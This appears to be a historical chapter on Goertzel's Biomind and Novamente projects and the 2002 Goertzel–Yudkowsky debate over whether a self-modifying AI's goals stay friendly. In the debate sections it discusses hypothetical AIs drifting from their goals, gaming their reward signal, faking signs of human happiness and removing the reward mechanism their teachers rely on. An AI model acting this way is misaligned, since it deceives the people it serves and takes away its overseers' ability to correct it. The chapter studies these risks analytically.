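By June 2001, less than three months after Webmind closed, about a dozen of its former staff were working without pay on a new start-up. Most of them were in Belo Horizonte, where Cassio Pennachin again led the engineers. Goertzel had talked about the start-up at Extro 5, a conference for enthusiasts of radical technology, and a week later e-mailed a business plan to people he had met there. In *Cognitive Bioscience*, Goertzel (2001) asked for anything from $1,000 to $1 million. He explained that he couldn't wait for the lawyers to finish with Webmind because "all of us who are now working for free need to eat".

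### Selling AI to biologists

The start-up planned to sell software for analysing gene and protein expression data, which show which genes are active in a cell and which proteins it makes. New laboratory instruments were producing huge amounts of these data. The company would charge individual biologists several thousand dollars for a desktop program, and large customers six figures for a database and a pattern finder. The products would all run on Biomind, a new version of Webmind's AI Engine, and the company soon renamed itself Biomind.

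Goertzel also thought molecular biology was a good first subject for a young AI. A program without eyes or hands can't easily learn about the everyday human world, but understanding most gene data doesn't require human common sense. He considered computer code a poor first subject, even though an AI would have to master it to improve itself, because it consists mostly of processes rather than data. By mid-2002 he hoped to start experiments in which people would talk with the program about genes and proteins.

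The first $100,000 would pay six Brazilian engineers for six months, since they cost about a third as much as Americans. Goertzel expected that with $1 million the company would make a profit within about a year and have revenues of $20–80 million or more in 2003. The first product was to go on sale in February 2002. But in a résumé from about mid-2002, Goertzel still called Biomind "as-yet unfunded", and the test version of its first program was due that summer. By comparison, Webmind had raised roughly $21 million from private investors, according to the same résumé.

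Goertzel's own salary came from a $100,000 grant from the foundation of the financier Jeffrey Epstein, who pleaded guilty to sex offences in 2008. The grant paid for a one-year research post at the University of New Mexico. When Goertzel wrote the résumé, the post was nearly over and he was looking for a full-time job.

The new company didn't own Webmind's designs either. A large firm and Webmind's former chief executive, Andy Siciliano, were planning to buy the designs out of the bankruptcy. Goertzel agreed to give the future owners a share of his company, and in return his team could use the old designs and code.

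Goertzel told investors that much of the work in making and selling biology software would not advance general AI. He still thought it was the best route unless someone offered a lot of money for research, because profits from one market could pay for more ambitious work later. People who preferred to support the research directly could donate to the Real AI Institute, a non-profit he and his colleagues had set up. His first enquiries suggested that donations would be much harder to get than investments, so he put most of his effort into the company.

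### Living on contracts

Later in 2001, Goertzel and his colleagues founded Novamente LLC to continue the work on general AI. The company shared people and technology with Biomind. Pennachin became chief technology officer of both companies, according to the publisher's page for Goertzel and Pennachin's *Artificial General Intelligence*. Before that, he had run a Brazilian software consultancy and led a team writing software for the biotech firm Proteometrics. Another Webmind veteran, Stephan Vladimir Bugaj, was chief software architect at Proteometrics in 2001.

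Biomind licensed its software to two US government bodies, the National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases and the Centers for Disease Control (CDC), according to Lifeboat Foundation's *Dr. Ben Goertzel*, a biography from the middle of the decade. Conscious Robots' *Ben Goertzel*, a company profile from September 2008, lists Novamente's clients as the defence contractors Northrop Grumman and CACI, the clinical centre of the US National Institutes of Health, the CDC, and several Internet and health-care firms. It gives the staff as "20+", with a headquarters in Silicon Valley and a development office near Washington. Goertzel also built trading systems for hedge funds in Connecticut and San Francisco, according to UMBC Ebiquity's *Ben Goertzel*.

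This way of working kept the group together. Webmind had closed after less than four years, when one large investor pulled out. Novamente never had an investor that big, so it didn't face the same risk, and it was still in business seven years after its founding.

Contract work took time away from research on general AI, because customers pay to have their own problems solved and few of them need a general intelligence. The company's commercial plans also kept changing. The Lifeboat Foundation's biography describes Novamente as working on software that answers questions in ordinary English, and by 2008 the company was making characters for online games. Twenty-odd people had to handle the contracts, the products and the research, whereas Webmind had about twice as many people working on the AI alone.

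Money wasn't the only reason for slow progress. In *Virtual Easter Egg Hunting*, a paper from about 2006 or 2007, Goertzel blamed the usual difficulties of large software projects and the many details that the overall design had left open, each of which had to be defined and tested. Webmind's builders, by contrast, had believed their design was essentially complete.

### What the engine kept from Webmind

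Soon after the bankruptcy, Goertzel decided that Webmind's "one bad mistake" on the technical side had been to build the AI Engine as a system of Java agents, which never ran fast enough. In June 2001 he reported that three people had rewritten about a third of the design in C in only two months. But about five years later, the team had moved to C++ and the Novamente Cognition Engine was still incomplete.

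| Part of the system | Webmind | Novamente |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Programming language | Java, with some C at the end | C++ |
| Knowledge | Nodes and links that are themselves agents | Nodes and links stored in a table |
| Reasoning | Ideas from Pei Wang's NARS, plus a version based on probability | Probabilistic Logic Networks |
| Learning how to act | Crossing and mutating small programs | MOSES, which adds statistics to this |
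| Choosing what to think about | Activation that spreads along links | Two artificial currencies |
| Place to learn | A chat window and a world of files | A simulated 3D world |

Novamente kept most of Webmind's idea, including a baby mind that people would have to teach, but its nodes and links were no longer agents. They were entries in a table, called "Atoms", and a limited set of processes called MindAgents worked on them. For example, one MindAgent might look for frequent patterns while another drew logical conclusions. Some nodes represented the system's goals and its pleasure, which Goertzel and Yudkowsky argued about in 2002.

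Goertzel thought that the parts of a general AI system had to be designed in detail for their effect on the whole. He doubted that connecting the best programs for vision, language and so on from different teams would work. His view is reasonable, since parts built separately may need their information in incompatible forms. But a project that follows his approach is hard to judge halfway through, because no single part has to be impressive by itself.

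The attention system was supposed to stop the engine from wasting its time and memory. Each Atom holds two currencies, one for short-term and one for long-term importance. The long-term balance changes in every cycle by a simple rule:

new balance = old balance − rent × memory used + fee × number of uses + rewards

Suppose an Atom starts with 100 units, its rent is 5 per cycle and it earns 3 each time a process uses it. If nothing uses it, its balance reaches zero after 20 cycles. If processes use it twice per cycle, its balance grows by one unit per cycle. When memory runs short, the system deletes the Atoms with the lowest balances. The short-term currency determines which Atoms the MindAgents pick next, and Atoms pass some of it to others that, by the system's estimate, may help them become important again.

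This rule serves the same purpose as forgetting did in the psynet model but is much more precise. When Goertzel published it, however, he had only an incomplete prototype of the attention system.

### A deduction in Probabilistic Logic Networks

Probabilistic Logic Networks (PLN) grew out of the probability-based version of Webmind's reasoning module. According to *PLN and NARS* (2024), Wang's system weighs evidence without relying on the assumptions of probability theory, while PLN combines probability with term logic and predicate logic. Term logic links pairs of concepts ("penguins are birds"), and predicate logic can express more complicated relations ("every child has a mother"). According to the team's book on the method, *Probabilistic Logic Networks* (2008), they originally developed PLN for general AI.

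Every Atom has two numbers, as in Webmind. The first, its strength, is now a probability, and the second is the weight of evidence behind that probability.

In a hypothetical zoo of 1,000 animals, 200 are birds, and 180 of the birds can fly. Altogether 500 animals can fly, because the zoo also has many bats and insects. A program must estimate the probability that an animal from one enclosure can fly, given that 80% of the animals there are birds.

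Call the enclosure's animals A, the birds B and the flying animals C, and write P(C|A) for the probability that an animal in A is also in C. The program knows four numbers: P(B|A) = 0.8, P(C|B) = 0.9, P(B) = 0.2 and P(C) = 0.5. PLN's standard rule for deduction is:

P(C|A) = P(B|A) × P(C|B) + (1 − P(B|A)) × (P(C) − P(B) × P(C|B)) / (1 − P(B))

The first half covers the birds. An animal in the enclosure has an 80% chance of being a bird, and a bird has a 90% chance of flying, so the chance that the animal is a bird that flies is 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72.

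The second half covers the chance that an animal in the enclosure is not a bird, which is 1 − 0.8 = 0.2. To find out how often such animals fly, the rule subtracts the zoo's flying birds (0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18) from all its flying animals (0.5). That leaves 0.32, or 320 animals. The rule then divides this by the share of the zoo's animals that aren't birds (0.8), which gives 0.4, so 40% of the non-birds can fly. This half therefore adds 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.08, and the answer is 0.72 + 0.08 = 0.80.

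The rule assumes that once we know whether an animal is a bird, knowing whether it is in the enclosure doesn't help us predict whether it flies. In technical terms, A and C are independent both within B and outside it. The four numbers don't determine an answer without this assumption. Making it lets the program chain together facts it learned separately, which is very useful to a system with millions of links.

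But the assumption can fail badly. Suppose this is the Antarctic enclosure, which holds 5 seals and the zoo's only flightless birds, 20 penguins. As before, 80% of the animals are birds, but none can fly. The rule is off by 80 percentage points, although every number the program started with was correct.

A program that also has data on penguins can make a much better estimate by using them as the middle term. Penguins make up 80% of the enclosure and 2% of the zoo, and none of them fly. The same rule now gives 0.8 × 0 + 0.2 × 0.5 / 0.98, or about 10%. That is still too high, because the rule treats the seals as typical of the zoo's other animals. The accuracy of an estimate therefore depends a good deal on which of its many links the program combines. Selecting those links is called inference control, and Goertzel described Novamente's methods for it as "relatively crude".

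PLN can also combine pairs of links in less certain ways. Induction goes from "penguins are birds" and "penguins swim" to the guess that birds swim. Abduction goes from "penguins swim" and "seals swim" to the guess that penguins are seals. These guesses are often wrong, so the system needs the second number to record how little evidence supports them.

### Evolving programs with MOSES

PLN is suited to facts, but an agent also has to learn how to do things. Novamente used MOSES (meta-optimizing semantic evolutionary search) for this. Moshe Looks described the method in his 2006 doctoral thesis at Washington University.

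Webmind simply crossed and mutated programs, but the number of possible programs grows explosively with their length, and most random changes break a program. UgoTrade's *Artificial General Intelligence in Second Life* (2007), an article based on an interview with Goertzel, gives this explosive growth as the reason for using evolution only together with other methods.

MOSES therefore builds a statistical model of what the best programs have in common and uses it to generate new ones that are likely to share those features. For example, if 45 of the best 50 programs for fetching a ball put walking to the ball before closing the hand, MOSES can use that order in most of the next programs instead of relying on chance to produce it again.

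In the full design, PLN and MOSES would use each other's results. Novamente could turn a conclusion about how to reach a goal into a program, or turn a program back into facts that PLN could reason about. When Goertzel described the system in *Virtual Easter Egg Hunting*, both methods worked, but his team hadn't yet fully connected them and had done few experiments evolving programs with complicated structures.

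### Fetch, tag and the word "near"

Novamente's first lessons took place in AGISim, a simulated 3D world similar to a video game. Novamente controlled one small humanoid figure, and a human teacher controlled another.

*Probabilistic Logic Based Reinforcement Learning of Simple Embodied Behaviors* (Goertzel, Heljakka and colleagues, 2007) describes how the team taught the figure to play fetch. The teacher gave partial rewards for progress towards the whole behaviour. A pattern-finding program picked out regularities in what the figure perceived and did, and PLN used these to work out which actions were likely to bring rewards. The team left out MOSES and the attention system to see what PLN could do by itself. The experiment supports the claim that a logic for abstract reasoning can also be used to learn a simple physical game, but it doesn't test whether the different methods help one another.

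The team also had the system try tag, learning the names of objects, and a test that the psychologist Jean Piaget devised for babies. In the test, an adult hides a toy several times at place A and then, in full view, hides it at place B. Babies under about a year old often keep looking for it at A. Goertzel wrote that the system could carry out all these tasks "in various cases", but he only conjectured that it would become reliable at them. Without success rates, it is hard to say how well it performed.

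A more interesting experiment concerned the word "near". MOSES analyzed examples of objects in AGISim and found the rule that if one thing is near a second and the second is near a third, the first tends to be near the third. The team then typed in simple English sentences saying that China is near Korea and somewhat near Pakistan. PLN applied the rule from the simulated world to these sentences and inferred that Pakistan is slightly near Korea.

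Here the system used something it had learned from simulated experience to reason about places it had never perceived, and two of its main methods contributed to the result. But it relied on a separate program, RelEx, to analyse the English sentences and turn them into nodes and links, using language rules that Novamente hadn't learned. Goertzel openly called this way of feeding in knowledge "cheating". The rule also needs careful handling, because a long enough chain of neighbouring places can link opposite sides of the world.

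These games were a long way from Goertzel's final aim for Novamente, an "artificial scientist" that would read data and papers from the Internet and make discoveries with human colleagues. He hypothesized that science needs no kinds of mental mechanism beyond those a child needs to hunt for Easter eggs with other children, think about where the others might look and learn from the result. If so, a system that masters the egg hunt mostly needs more experience and bigger computers to do science; if not, success at fetch is very little evidence of progress toward it. Novamente couldn't settle the question because it couldn't yet handle the social side of egg hunting. Goertzel thought getting past the level of an infant would require the attention system and a closer connection between PLN and MOSES.

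### The virtual dog

In 2007 the company found a business that looked much closer to its research. Online worlds such as Second Life had many users and plenty of virtual pets, but the pets were not very clever. Novamente partnered with the Electric Sheep Company, which made content for these worlds, to produce pets that could learn.

Goertzel gave good reasons for the move. Simulated bodies are cheap, while robots are expensive and still had trouble seeing and walking. Every owner would also be an unpaid teacher, so an AI might have thousands of teachers. The UgoTrade interview lists ways to earn money from this, including small payments for an agent's new skills and school fees for virtual babies. Talking parrots would come after the dogs, and the babies would come after the parrots. Goertzel told the BBC's technology correspondent that "you would get one and it would be yours for the next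 18 years," referring to the babies.

In that report, *Online worlds to be AI incubators* (Ward, 2007), Goertzel also said that Novamente had "a pretty fully functioning animal brain". Ward added that some of the behaviour and goals came from scripts. A *New Scientist* article from March 2008, which a robotics blog reposted as *Virtual pets that can learn* (2010), shows how much of the dog's behaviour was its own.

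To teach the dog to sit, its owner typed a message announcing a lesson called "sit". The owner's figure then sat down, and the dog copied parts of what it had seen. At first it might copy the wrong parts and lie down instead. It tried variations, keeping those that earned "good dog" and dropping those that got "bad dog". In this way Goertzel taught his dogs to fetch, dance a few steps, and kick, dribble and fake a shot with a football.

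The programmers had already done a lot of the work. They had programmed the dog to seek praise and given it hunger, thirst and a tendency to explore. It didn't need to see, because the virtual world supplied the exact position of every object. Goertzel had also programmed the link between a human's leg movements and the dog's own legs. The dog itself learned which movements, in which variation, its owner meant by a new word.

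It could also learn habits that nobody had planned. The software recorded everything that happened and looked for sequences that tended to come before food or praise. A dog might learn to touch its bowl when a person walked in, because that made food more likely. Goertzel called this "rudimentary gestural communication" and hoped it would lead to language. Real dogs learn the same behavior through simple conditioning, and it is far simpler than forming a sentence.

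In *An Integrative Methodology for Teaching Embodied Non-Linguistic Agents, Applied to Virtual Animals*, Goertzel, Pennachin and colleagues (2008) called the teaching method imitative-reinforcement-corrective learning. The owner shows the behaviour, rewards attempts at it and can correct the pet while it is trying. The team could switch the learning algorithm between MOSES-style evolutionary learning and hill climbing, which starts with one program, makes a small change and keeps it if the result is better. Hill climbing is one of the oldest and simplest methods in AI, so if it can teach a virtual dog to sit, that success isn't much evidence for the rest of Novamente's design.

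Deb Roy, an AI researcher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, made a similar point in the *New Scientist* article. He found the ideas "lovely and powerful" but asked what results put Goertzel's team ahead of others who had tried similar things. He also worried that people would get tired of training their pets. Novamente's answer to this was to pool on its servers what all the pets learned, so that a trick one dog had mastered would be easier for the next to learn. Roy's first question was harder to answer, because the demonstrations, though charming, didn't compare the dog with a simpler program given the same lessons.

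Novamente expected to release the pets later in 2008. The dog's software ended up in the open-source OpenCog project, and *Embodied NLP* describes a later OpenCog version that could answer simple questions about itself and its life.

### Ten years, "if we really, really try"

In 2006, while Novamente was still learning infant-level tasks, Goertzel gave a talk called "Ten Years to a Positive Singularity – If We Really, Really Try", meaning a Singularity that turns out well for people. By August 2008 the title had become "Nine Years to a Positive Singularity", and the talk presented virtual worlds as one possible route to general AI. When The New Atlantis covered Goertzel's appearance at the 2009 Singularity Summit, the number was down to seven. Its reporter noted a caveat: "it was ten years if we really tried."

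Webmind's finishing date had kept moving later, but this forecast stayed at about 2016, which is both ten years from 2006 and seven from 2009. That year passed without a Singularity, but the forecast was conditional. Almost two decades after it was made, Chace accepts the condition in *Never work with children or animals … or humans* and says that humanity never really tried.

Novamente didn't have the resources that Goertzel wanted. Its twenty people spent much of their time on other people's problems, which fell far short of the great effort by the species that his forecast depended on. That condition protects the forecast from almost any outcome, because a miss can always be blamed on too little effort. It also assumes that the design was sound and only needed more work. Webmind had far more money and staff, and it still closed before anyone could test its parts together properly. Goertzel's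 team hadn't tested Novamente's parts together either when he gave the talk in 2006. In the introduction to their book *Contemporary Approaches to Artificial General Intelligence*, which included a chapter on Novamente, Pennachin and Goertzel conceded that none of the approaches it covered had yet had much success.

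## The 2002 argument over whether Novamente's goals would stay friendly

In early 2002, when Novamente was less than a year old, Yudkowsky asked Goertzel to write something about its goal system. Goertzel put this off because he found that part of the design hard to explain by itself. While editing a chapter for a book on Novamente, he wrote a few paragraphs about Friendly AI. He sent them to the SL4 mailing list on 8 March as *Novamente goal system* (Goertzel, 2002), calling them "not at all polished". The argument over whether an AI's goals can stay stable continued on the list into May.

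### Pleasure and the MaximizeFriendliness node

Novamente stored its goals as nodes in the same network as its knowledge. The goals in effect competed for activation, which determined how strongly each one influenced the system. The design had no built-in hierarchy of goals.

The simplest goal was to satisfy the PleasureNode, which played roughly the role of the chemical and electrical signals that produce pleasure in a brain. Goertzel expected more complicated goals to grow out of this one. The action that brings the most pleasure in the next minute may not bring the most over a year, so a system pursuing lasting pleasure needs many subgoals, some with no obvious connection to pleasure. For example, tidying its memory might bring Novamente no pleasure today but leave room for discoveries next week.

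MaximizeFriendliness was another goal node, and Goertzel considered it very close to what Yudkowsky meant by Friendliness. In *Creating Friendly AI*, Yudkowsky had made Friendliness the supergoal from which all other goals get their value. Goertzel thought he could get much the same effect by having the programmers constantly pump activation into MaximizeFriendliness, so that it dominated the other goals. They would also encourage the system to link other goals to it as special cases. The goal "answer questions accurately", for example, would then become a way of being friendly.

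Novamente's arrangement was looser than Yudkowsky's, because a goal that stopped serving Friendliness could retain its activation and keep influencing the system. Whether Friendliness dominated also depended on parameter settings, which a self-modifying system could change.

### How a friendly goal could drift

Goertzel doubted that Friendliness would last even if it dominated at the start. He thought that an AI modifying itself with the aim of staying Friendly would almost inevitably, sooner or later, make a small error that left it slightly worse at judging what is Friendly. It would then use that worse judgement to plan its next modification, and over many modifications the small errors could add up to a large departure from Friendliness.

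Goertzel gave no numbers, so the ones in this table are only an illustration, based on the assumption that each modification has a fixed chance of preserving the goal, whatever happened in the earlier ones. If that chance is 99%, the goal survives *n* modifications with probability 0.99ⁿ.

| Number of modifications | Goal survives, at 99% each time | Goal survives, at 99.9% each time |
| --- | --- | --- |
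| 10 | 0.90 | 0.99 |
| 100 | 0.37 | 0.90 |
| 1,000 | 0.00004 | 0.37 |

To have a 90% chance of surviving 1,000 modifications, the AI could fail no more than about once in 9,500 modifications. That would be hard for a young program working on its own mind to achieve. But the result assumes that the chance of failure stays the same, and Yudkowsky had reasons to reject that assumption.

Goertzel also argued that the AI's concept of Friendliness might slowly change even if every modification succeeded. One could try to prevent this by giving the AI a second goal, never to let that concept change substantially. Goertzel thought this would be extremely hard to achieve, because every concept in a mind gets its meaning from all the others.

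For example, the Friendliness node might have links to "harm", "consent" and "person". If a much faster version of the AI revised its concept of a person to cover only minds that can keep up with it in conversation, the Friendliness node and its links would be unchanged, but the node would no longer apply to any human.

The danger depends on how deep the changes go. In a February message, which Christian Szegedy quoted in his reply, Goertzel had distinguished three degrees of self-modification. A human brain learns new ways of learning, but its low-level machinery stays fixed. A more flexible brain could add new neurotransmitters or change how its neurons conduct signals, and the most flexible could rebuild itself at the molecular level. The first kind of change might leave most of the concepts around Friendliness roughly as they were, but a hard takeoff would probably need the deeper kinds.

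Goertzel's point about meaning is a good objection to any safeguard that only checks whether the goal node has changed, but it doesn't prove that the goal itself must change. A concept can change a great deal and still refer to the same thing. When chemists discovered that water is made of hydrogen and oxygen, the concept of water acquired many new connections, but it still referred to the same substance. The question is whether anything would keep an AI's concept of Friendliness referring to the same thing as the concept changed.

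Goertzel thought it quite possible that an evolving Novamente could keep a human notion of Friendliness only by constantly dealing with friendly humans. He reasoned that people who often talk to each other tend to keep the same definitions, which is a large part of what culture does. He added that such contact was not a proven solution. The idea is also hard to reconcile with his prediction a year earlier that AIs would find other AIs more interesting than people. If that prediction was right, Novamente would gradually withdraw from the humans who were supposed to keep it friendly.

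### Weather systems and minds

By early May the discussion had moved to a thread called "supergoal stability". Goertzel argued that nobody can reliably predict from first principles whether a complex nonlinear system will be stable. He said informal arguments about the stability of weather had been popular until Edward Lorenz's work on chaos became well known in the 1970s. He expected the arguments about goal systems, including his own, to fare no better, and thought the real study of goal systems would begin with AIs about as intelligent as chimpanzees.

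Yudkowsky replied on 3 May that this was the wrong way to look at a Friendly AI, because weather has no goal, while a mind that is improving itself chooses its changes. He wrote that anyone who sees this process as random will overlook "the forces that make it more than random drift", and so won't be able to build a Friendly AI. In his view, if an observer looked at the finished system and saw only a nonlinear dynamic, rather than a mind that understands philosophy and is trying to improve, its designers would have failed completely.

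He thought it was better for designers to imagine creating a personal philosophy than giving orders to a human or building a tool. But he thought they couldn't rely on any such comparison, including his own, because it would lead them to expect behaviour that nobody had built in.

If Yudkowsky was right, the chance of failure needn't stay at 1%, because a mind that wants to stay Friendly can look for its own errors, and each improvement might make it better at finding them. If the chance of failure starts at 1% and falls by a tenth with every modification, the goal has about a 90% chance of surviving any number of modifications. But Goertzel's carpenter-like AI gets worse at judging. If the chance of failure instead rises by a tenth each time, the goal's chance of survival falls to about 36% after 25 modifications. The two men disagreed largely about whether an AI's ability to notice mistakes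 about Friendliness grows faster than the mistakes do.

In his message, Yudkowsky describes what success would look like but gives little reason to expect it. An AI can choose each change to itself carefully and still drift, just as people sometimes abandon the morals of their youth over forty years through steps that each seemed sensible. To notice the drift, it would need to compare itself with something other than its present opinions.

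In an e-mail of February 2002, Yudkowsky proposed a way to handle this, similar to his earlier idea that an AI should treat its goal code as evidence. He distinguished the AI's current goal system from what that system refers to, and the AI would keep trying to make the first a better approximation of the second. Without this extra machinery, he feared that goals would not drift at all and would be "automatically, eternally, and absolutely stable", even when they were stupid or wrong.

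This answers Goertzel's objection in principle, since small errors needn't accumulate if the AI keeps checking itself against the same external standard. But the AI has to know what its goals refer to, and it can only work that out with the concepts it has at the time. What programmers meant by Friendliness is much harder to measure than the gap a shelf has to fit into, especially for a mind whose concept of a person has changed.

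The timing of an error also mattered. Yudkowsky accepted that nobody writes a large program without errors, but in 2000 he thought that zero *unrecoverable* errors "should be doable". He said that programmers can correct a stupid AI, and a smart AI can recognise its own errors. In between, the AI may be too complicated for its programmers to correct but not yet wise enough to correct itself. Goertzel's small error would do the most damage at that stage.

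Later work supported half of Yudkowsky's position. Omohundro (2008) argued that almost all self-improving systems will tend to protect their goals from modification, whatever those goals are. That gives an AI a motive to resist drift, but Goertzel had never denied the motive. He doubted that the AI would be able to do it. (Goertzel came back to the problem with some mathematics in 2008.)

### Abstract values at the top

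Also in May, Goertzel published an essay, *Thoughts on AI Morality*, that proposed a different set of goals. It starts from his older hypothesis that minds organise themselves as dual networks. The network's hierarchy mattered for values because concepts become more abstract towards the top, and the part of the mind that deals with an abstract concept tends to control the parts that deal with its more specific cases. For instance, the part that handles "animal" would have a good deal of control over the part that handles "sparrow".

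Goertzel applied this to morality by separating basic values from derived ones. Nearly all humans value human life, which makes it a basic value. From it, people derive particular rules, and these vary enormously. Most Americans accepted capital punishment, while people in many other countries thought it barbaric. If humans with the same biology disagree this much, he argued, it would be foolish to expect an AI built on other principles to arrive at modern Western morals by itself. (A simulated human brain would at least start with human values, though it would have human aggression and selfishness too.)

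Goertzel then argued that the dual network is an "attractor", a state that complex systems tend to move towards, so an AI that keeps modifying itself would soon reorganise its values into this form, with the abstract ones on top. Yudkowsky's design did the reverse, placing the specific value of being good to humans above general ones like creativity, and Goertzel thought this would virtually guarantee an upheaval later. He also thought kindness to humans was an unnatural top priority for a radically nonhuman mind. He admitted that nobody had the science to estimate the chance of such an upheaval, but he guessed it was "extremely high" and took Yudkowsky's estimate to be fairly low.

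Yudkowsky himself had once noticed a similar weakness. In a passage that Dan Fabulich quoted in September 2000, he pointed out that the best way to play chess doesn't obviously depend on whether the player is friendly or hostile. The same is true of most tasks. So an AI would learn more and more about its subgoals, while its top-level goal of Friendliness might remain "crystalline and brittle". This suggests that a supergoal could be much less developed than the rest of the mind, though the reason has nothing to do with how abstract Friendliness is.

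Yudkowsky (2002), in *Ben's Thoughts on AI Morality*, published a partial reply to the essay on 6 May. He had read the manuscript of the Novamente book and thought he understood the source of Goertzel's intuition. In his view, Goertzel had confused two kinds of structure. Categories form a hierarchy by abstraction, as "sparrow", "bird" and "animal" do, while events are connected by what leads to what, and goals belong with events. For example, someone who saves money for a daughter's operation does it for her sake, even though "money" is a far more abstract category than "my daughter".

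He also thought that goals tend to involve categories at a middle level of abstraction, which psychologists call basic-level categories. These are usually the most abstract categories that people can still picture and handle in a uniform way. People can picture a chair and sit on one, for example, but they have no single picture of furniture or way of using it. Yudkowsky thought that much of what Friendliness involves is at this level for humans, and that an AI could come to see it the same way. Even very abstract goals could be stable if the AI knew how they were connected to concrete things and kept getting feedback on them, perhaps just from a programmer pressing a yes or no button.

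Yudkowsky is right to distinguish abstraction from rank, and Goertzel's own examples support the distinction. Goertzel listed "value and protect children" as a possible basic value of humans, although "child" is a very concrete category. His remaining argument is that abstraction and rank tend to go together anyway, because abstract parts of the mind control specific ones. That hypothesis could be true of minds that rewrite themselves, but he offered no evidence from any such mind, and he called the dual network itself "merely an hypothesis".

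Goertzel also oversimplified Yudkowsky's proposal. He summarised its top goal as "Be good to humans", whereas Yudkowsky cared more about the AI's ability to learn what Friendliness is. In an April 2002 e-mail, Yudkowsky wrote that it would be helpful but not necessary for him to get the content right, because "the *AI* is the one who has to get the content right". An objection to a fixed, specific rule therefore only partly applies to his proposal. But Yudkowsky's feedback button, like Goertzel's human company, works only while the AI still cares what the people involved think.

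### Easy and Hard values

Goertzel sorted the values he wanted an AI to have by how easily programmers could build them in. He called a value Easy if a program could measure mathematically how well it fulfilled that value. The satisfaction level of Novamente's PleasureNode rose when the system created new patterns, held a diverse set of patterns, or preserved old ones that had been valuable to it. The system could measure all three from the contents of its own network.

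Hard values involve concepts such as life and happiness, which a newborn AI lacks. A programmer can't tell it to feel pleasure when people are happy if it can't recognise a happy person. Humans are born with a lot that helps them do this, including brain circuits for reading faces. Friendliness to humans is also a Hard value, so Goertzel thought Yudkowsky had put the wrong kind of value at the top.

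Keeping itself healthy was also an Easy value, though Goertzel thought a mature AI might not need it as a basic one. His team had found in experiments with early prototypes that they had to include it, because a young system has to treat running out of memory as bad immediately, without first working out that this would eventually be bad for others. This is one of the few practical observations in the debate, but it isn't much of a problem for Yudkowsky's design, in which programmers could vouch for the connection between spare memory and Friendliness until the AI understood it.

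The Hard values were more of a problem because Goertzel expected that, by the time an AI had formed its own concept of happiness, its mind would be too complicated for programmers to adjust safely. Novamente would store the concept as a pattern spread over many nodes and links. The programmers would have to find the pattern and connect it to the PleasureNode, and the connection might change the concept. He also thought the AI would be fairly likely to undo such tinkering in later modifications.

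Goertzel preferred to train the system. Teachers would directly increase its pleasure when it was around living things and happy people, until it learned to value them. This would require good vision and hearing, which Novamente lacked. He was putting off work on them for at least a couple of years because he thought other problems were harder.

Training doesn't determine exactly what the system learns. If the teachers give it pleasure whenever they are smiling, it may come to value smiles, or the teachers' attention, or the pleasure signal itself. Novamente might also find easier ways to satisfy its PleasureNode, as Baby Webmind might with its happiness number, and the essay doesn't address this.

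Yudkowsky raised a different problem with learning from rewards in December 2002, in an argument with Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin. Yudkowsky said that a simple goal system based on reward and punishment would "short out" almost as soon as it could modify itself. The system would judge its reward mechanism by its current goals, and would remove the mechanism because it could only change those goals and so make the system less likely to achieve them. Hibbard thought Yudkowsky might be assuming a crude kind of reinforcement learning. If Yudkowsky's argument applies to Novamente, the people teaching it would have to finish before it learned to rewrite itself, because it might not let them continue afterwards.

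Hibbard was more optimistic than Goertzel about wiring in human happiness. He wrote in a May 2003 e-mail to SL4 that existing or near-future machine learning could recognise emotions in faces, voices and body language, and that an AI could use these as its measure of human happiness from the beginning. This would reduce the problem of the missing concept, but it would also tie the AI's basic value to outward signs of happiness, which a very capable system might learn to produce without making anyone happy.

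### Would the surviving values protect people?

Goertzel guessed that the Easy values were the most likely to survive repeated self-modification. He thought Hard values had "at least a prayer" if they were subordinate to suitable abstract ones. He thought specific rules like "be good to humans" were the most likely to drift, which implies that the more a value has to do with people, the less likely it is to last.

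The Easy values could well survive without benefiting humans. An AI could keep creating diverse new patterns by studying mathematics forever. It could preserve the valuable patterns in human culture by storing a copy of every book, along with human genomes, and then use the land and energy people now use for something else. Goertzel saw at least part of this danger. He wrote that an AI might become superhumanly intelligent without ever learning to tell whether a person is happy, because its interests had turned to mathematics, astronomical data and other AIs.

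Goertzel thought compassion, which he described as indirectly feeling what others feel, would be the key to having future AIs treat people well. But compassion requires an AI to recognise how others feel, which he found hard to build in.

Even the more general value of life might not be enough. Early in the essay, Goertzel wrote that he didn't want an Earth full of AIs that feel about humans "as most humans feel about cows and sheep". He later explained that if an AI's basic value is life in general, it may value human life only as a derived value, much as humans value cows. Humans value cows to some extent but also eat them. Goertzel's plan might make an AI's values more stable, but it could lead to the outcome he hoped to avoid.

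This doesn't show that Yudkowsky's plan was better. If Goertzel was right about drift, a Friendliness supergoal would protect people only until it changed. Yudkowsky was at least trying to preserve a goal that would protect them if it lasted. Goertzel said his approach didn't guarantee that an AI 10,000 times smarter than humans would keep its original values, and he called all his remarks speculation and intuition.

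### When to stop

Since theory couldn't settle the question, Goertzel wanted to wait for experiments on AIs that were fairly intelligent but below human level. This makes sense as long as the experimenters can switch off the system. But the essay doesn't specify what result should make them stop. It would be a useful warning if a chimp-level AI's goals drifted, but stable goals would be only weak evidence about a system that could redesign its whole mind, because the chimp-level AI would never have faced changes that large.

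According to Goertzel, Yudkowsky wanted to keep an AI away from the outside world, including the Internet, until it adequately understood Friendliness. Its designers would need a way to tell real understanding from a good imitation.

In a May 2003 message that Hibbard quoted, Goertzel wrote that a slow takeoff would leave time for government regulation and careful peer review, but a hard takeoff would not. He expected a "semi-hard takeoff, which doesn't really bring much reassurance". Hibbard wanted to require designers to convince regulators that their systems were safe, but only once machines showed real intelligence, which he thought was decades away. He thought earlier regulation would do more harm than good, so his proposal placed no limit on Novamente's experiments at the time.

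Yudkowsky reached a much stricter view in late 2002, some months after the exchange about Novamente. In *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* (Yudkowsky, 2008), he recalled that once he saw the danger of his 1997 designs, he concluded that he should have refused to proceed "until I know positively that the ground is safe". He had previously argued, as others still did, that a project that delays for safety will lose to one that doesn't. He now thought this argument missed the point, because being more careful than every rival project doesn't make a design safe. He also described how hard it was to tell other AGI researchers that he wasn't ready to write code, since they gave credit mainly for writing it or at least being ready to.

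Under that rule, Novamente's programmers would have had to stop before building anything capable of serious self-modification, and perhaps much earlier. Shane Legg, the former Webmind engineer, objected in the comments that anyone who tries to solve Friendliness without a concrete AGI design will probably miss important things. He also expected the solution to take longer than building the first powerful AGI, so anyone who waited for it was unlikely to build one first. Another reader replied that there is no point in building AGI sooner unless you know that your plan leads to a good outcome.

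## The Singularity Institute's sponsorship of OpenCog from 2008

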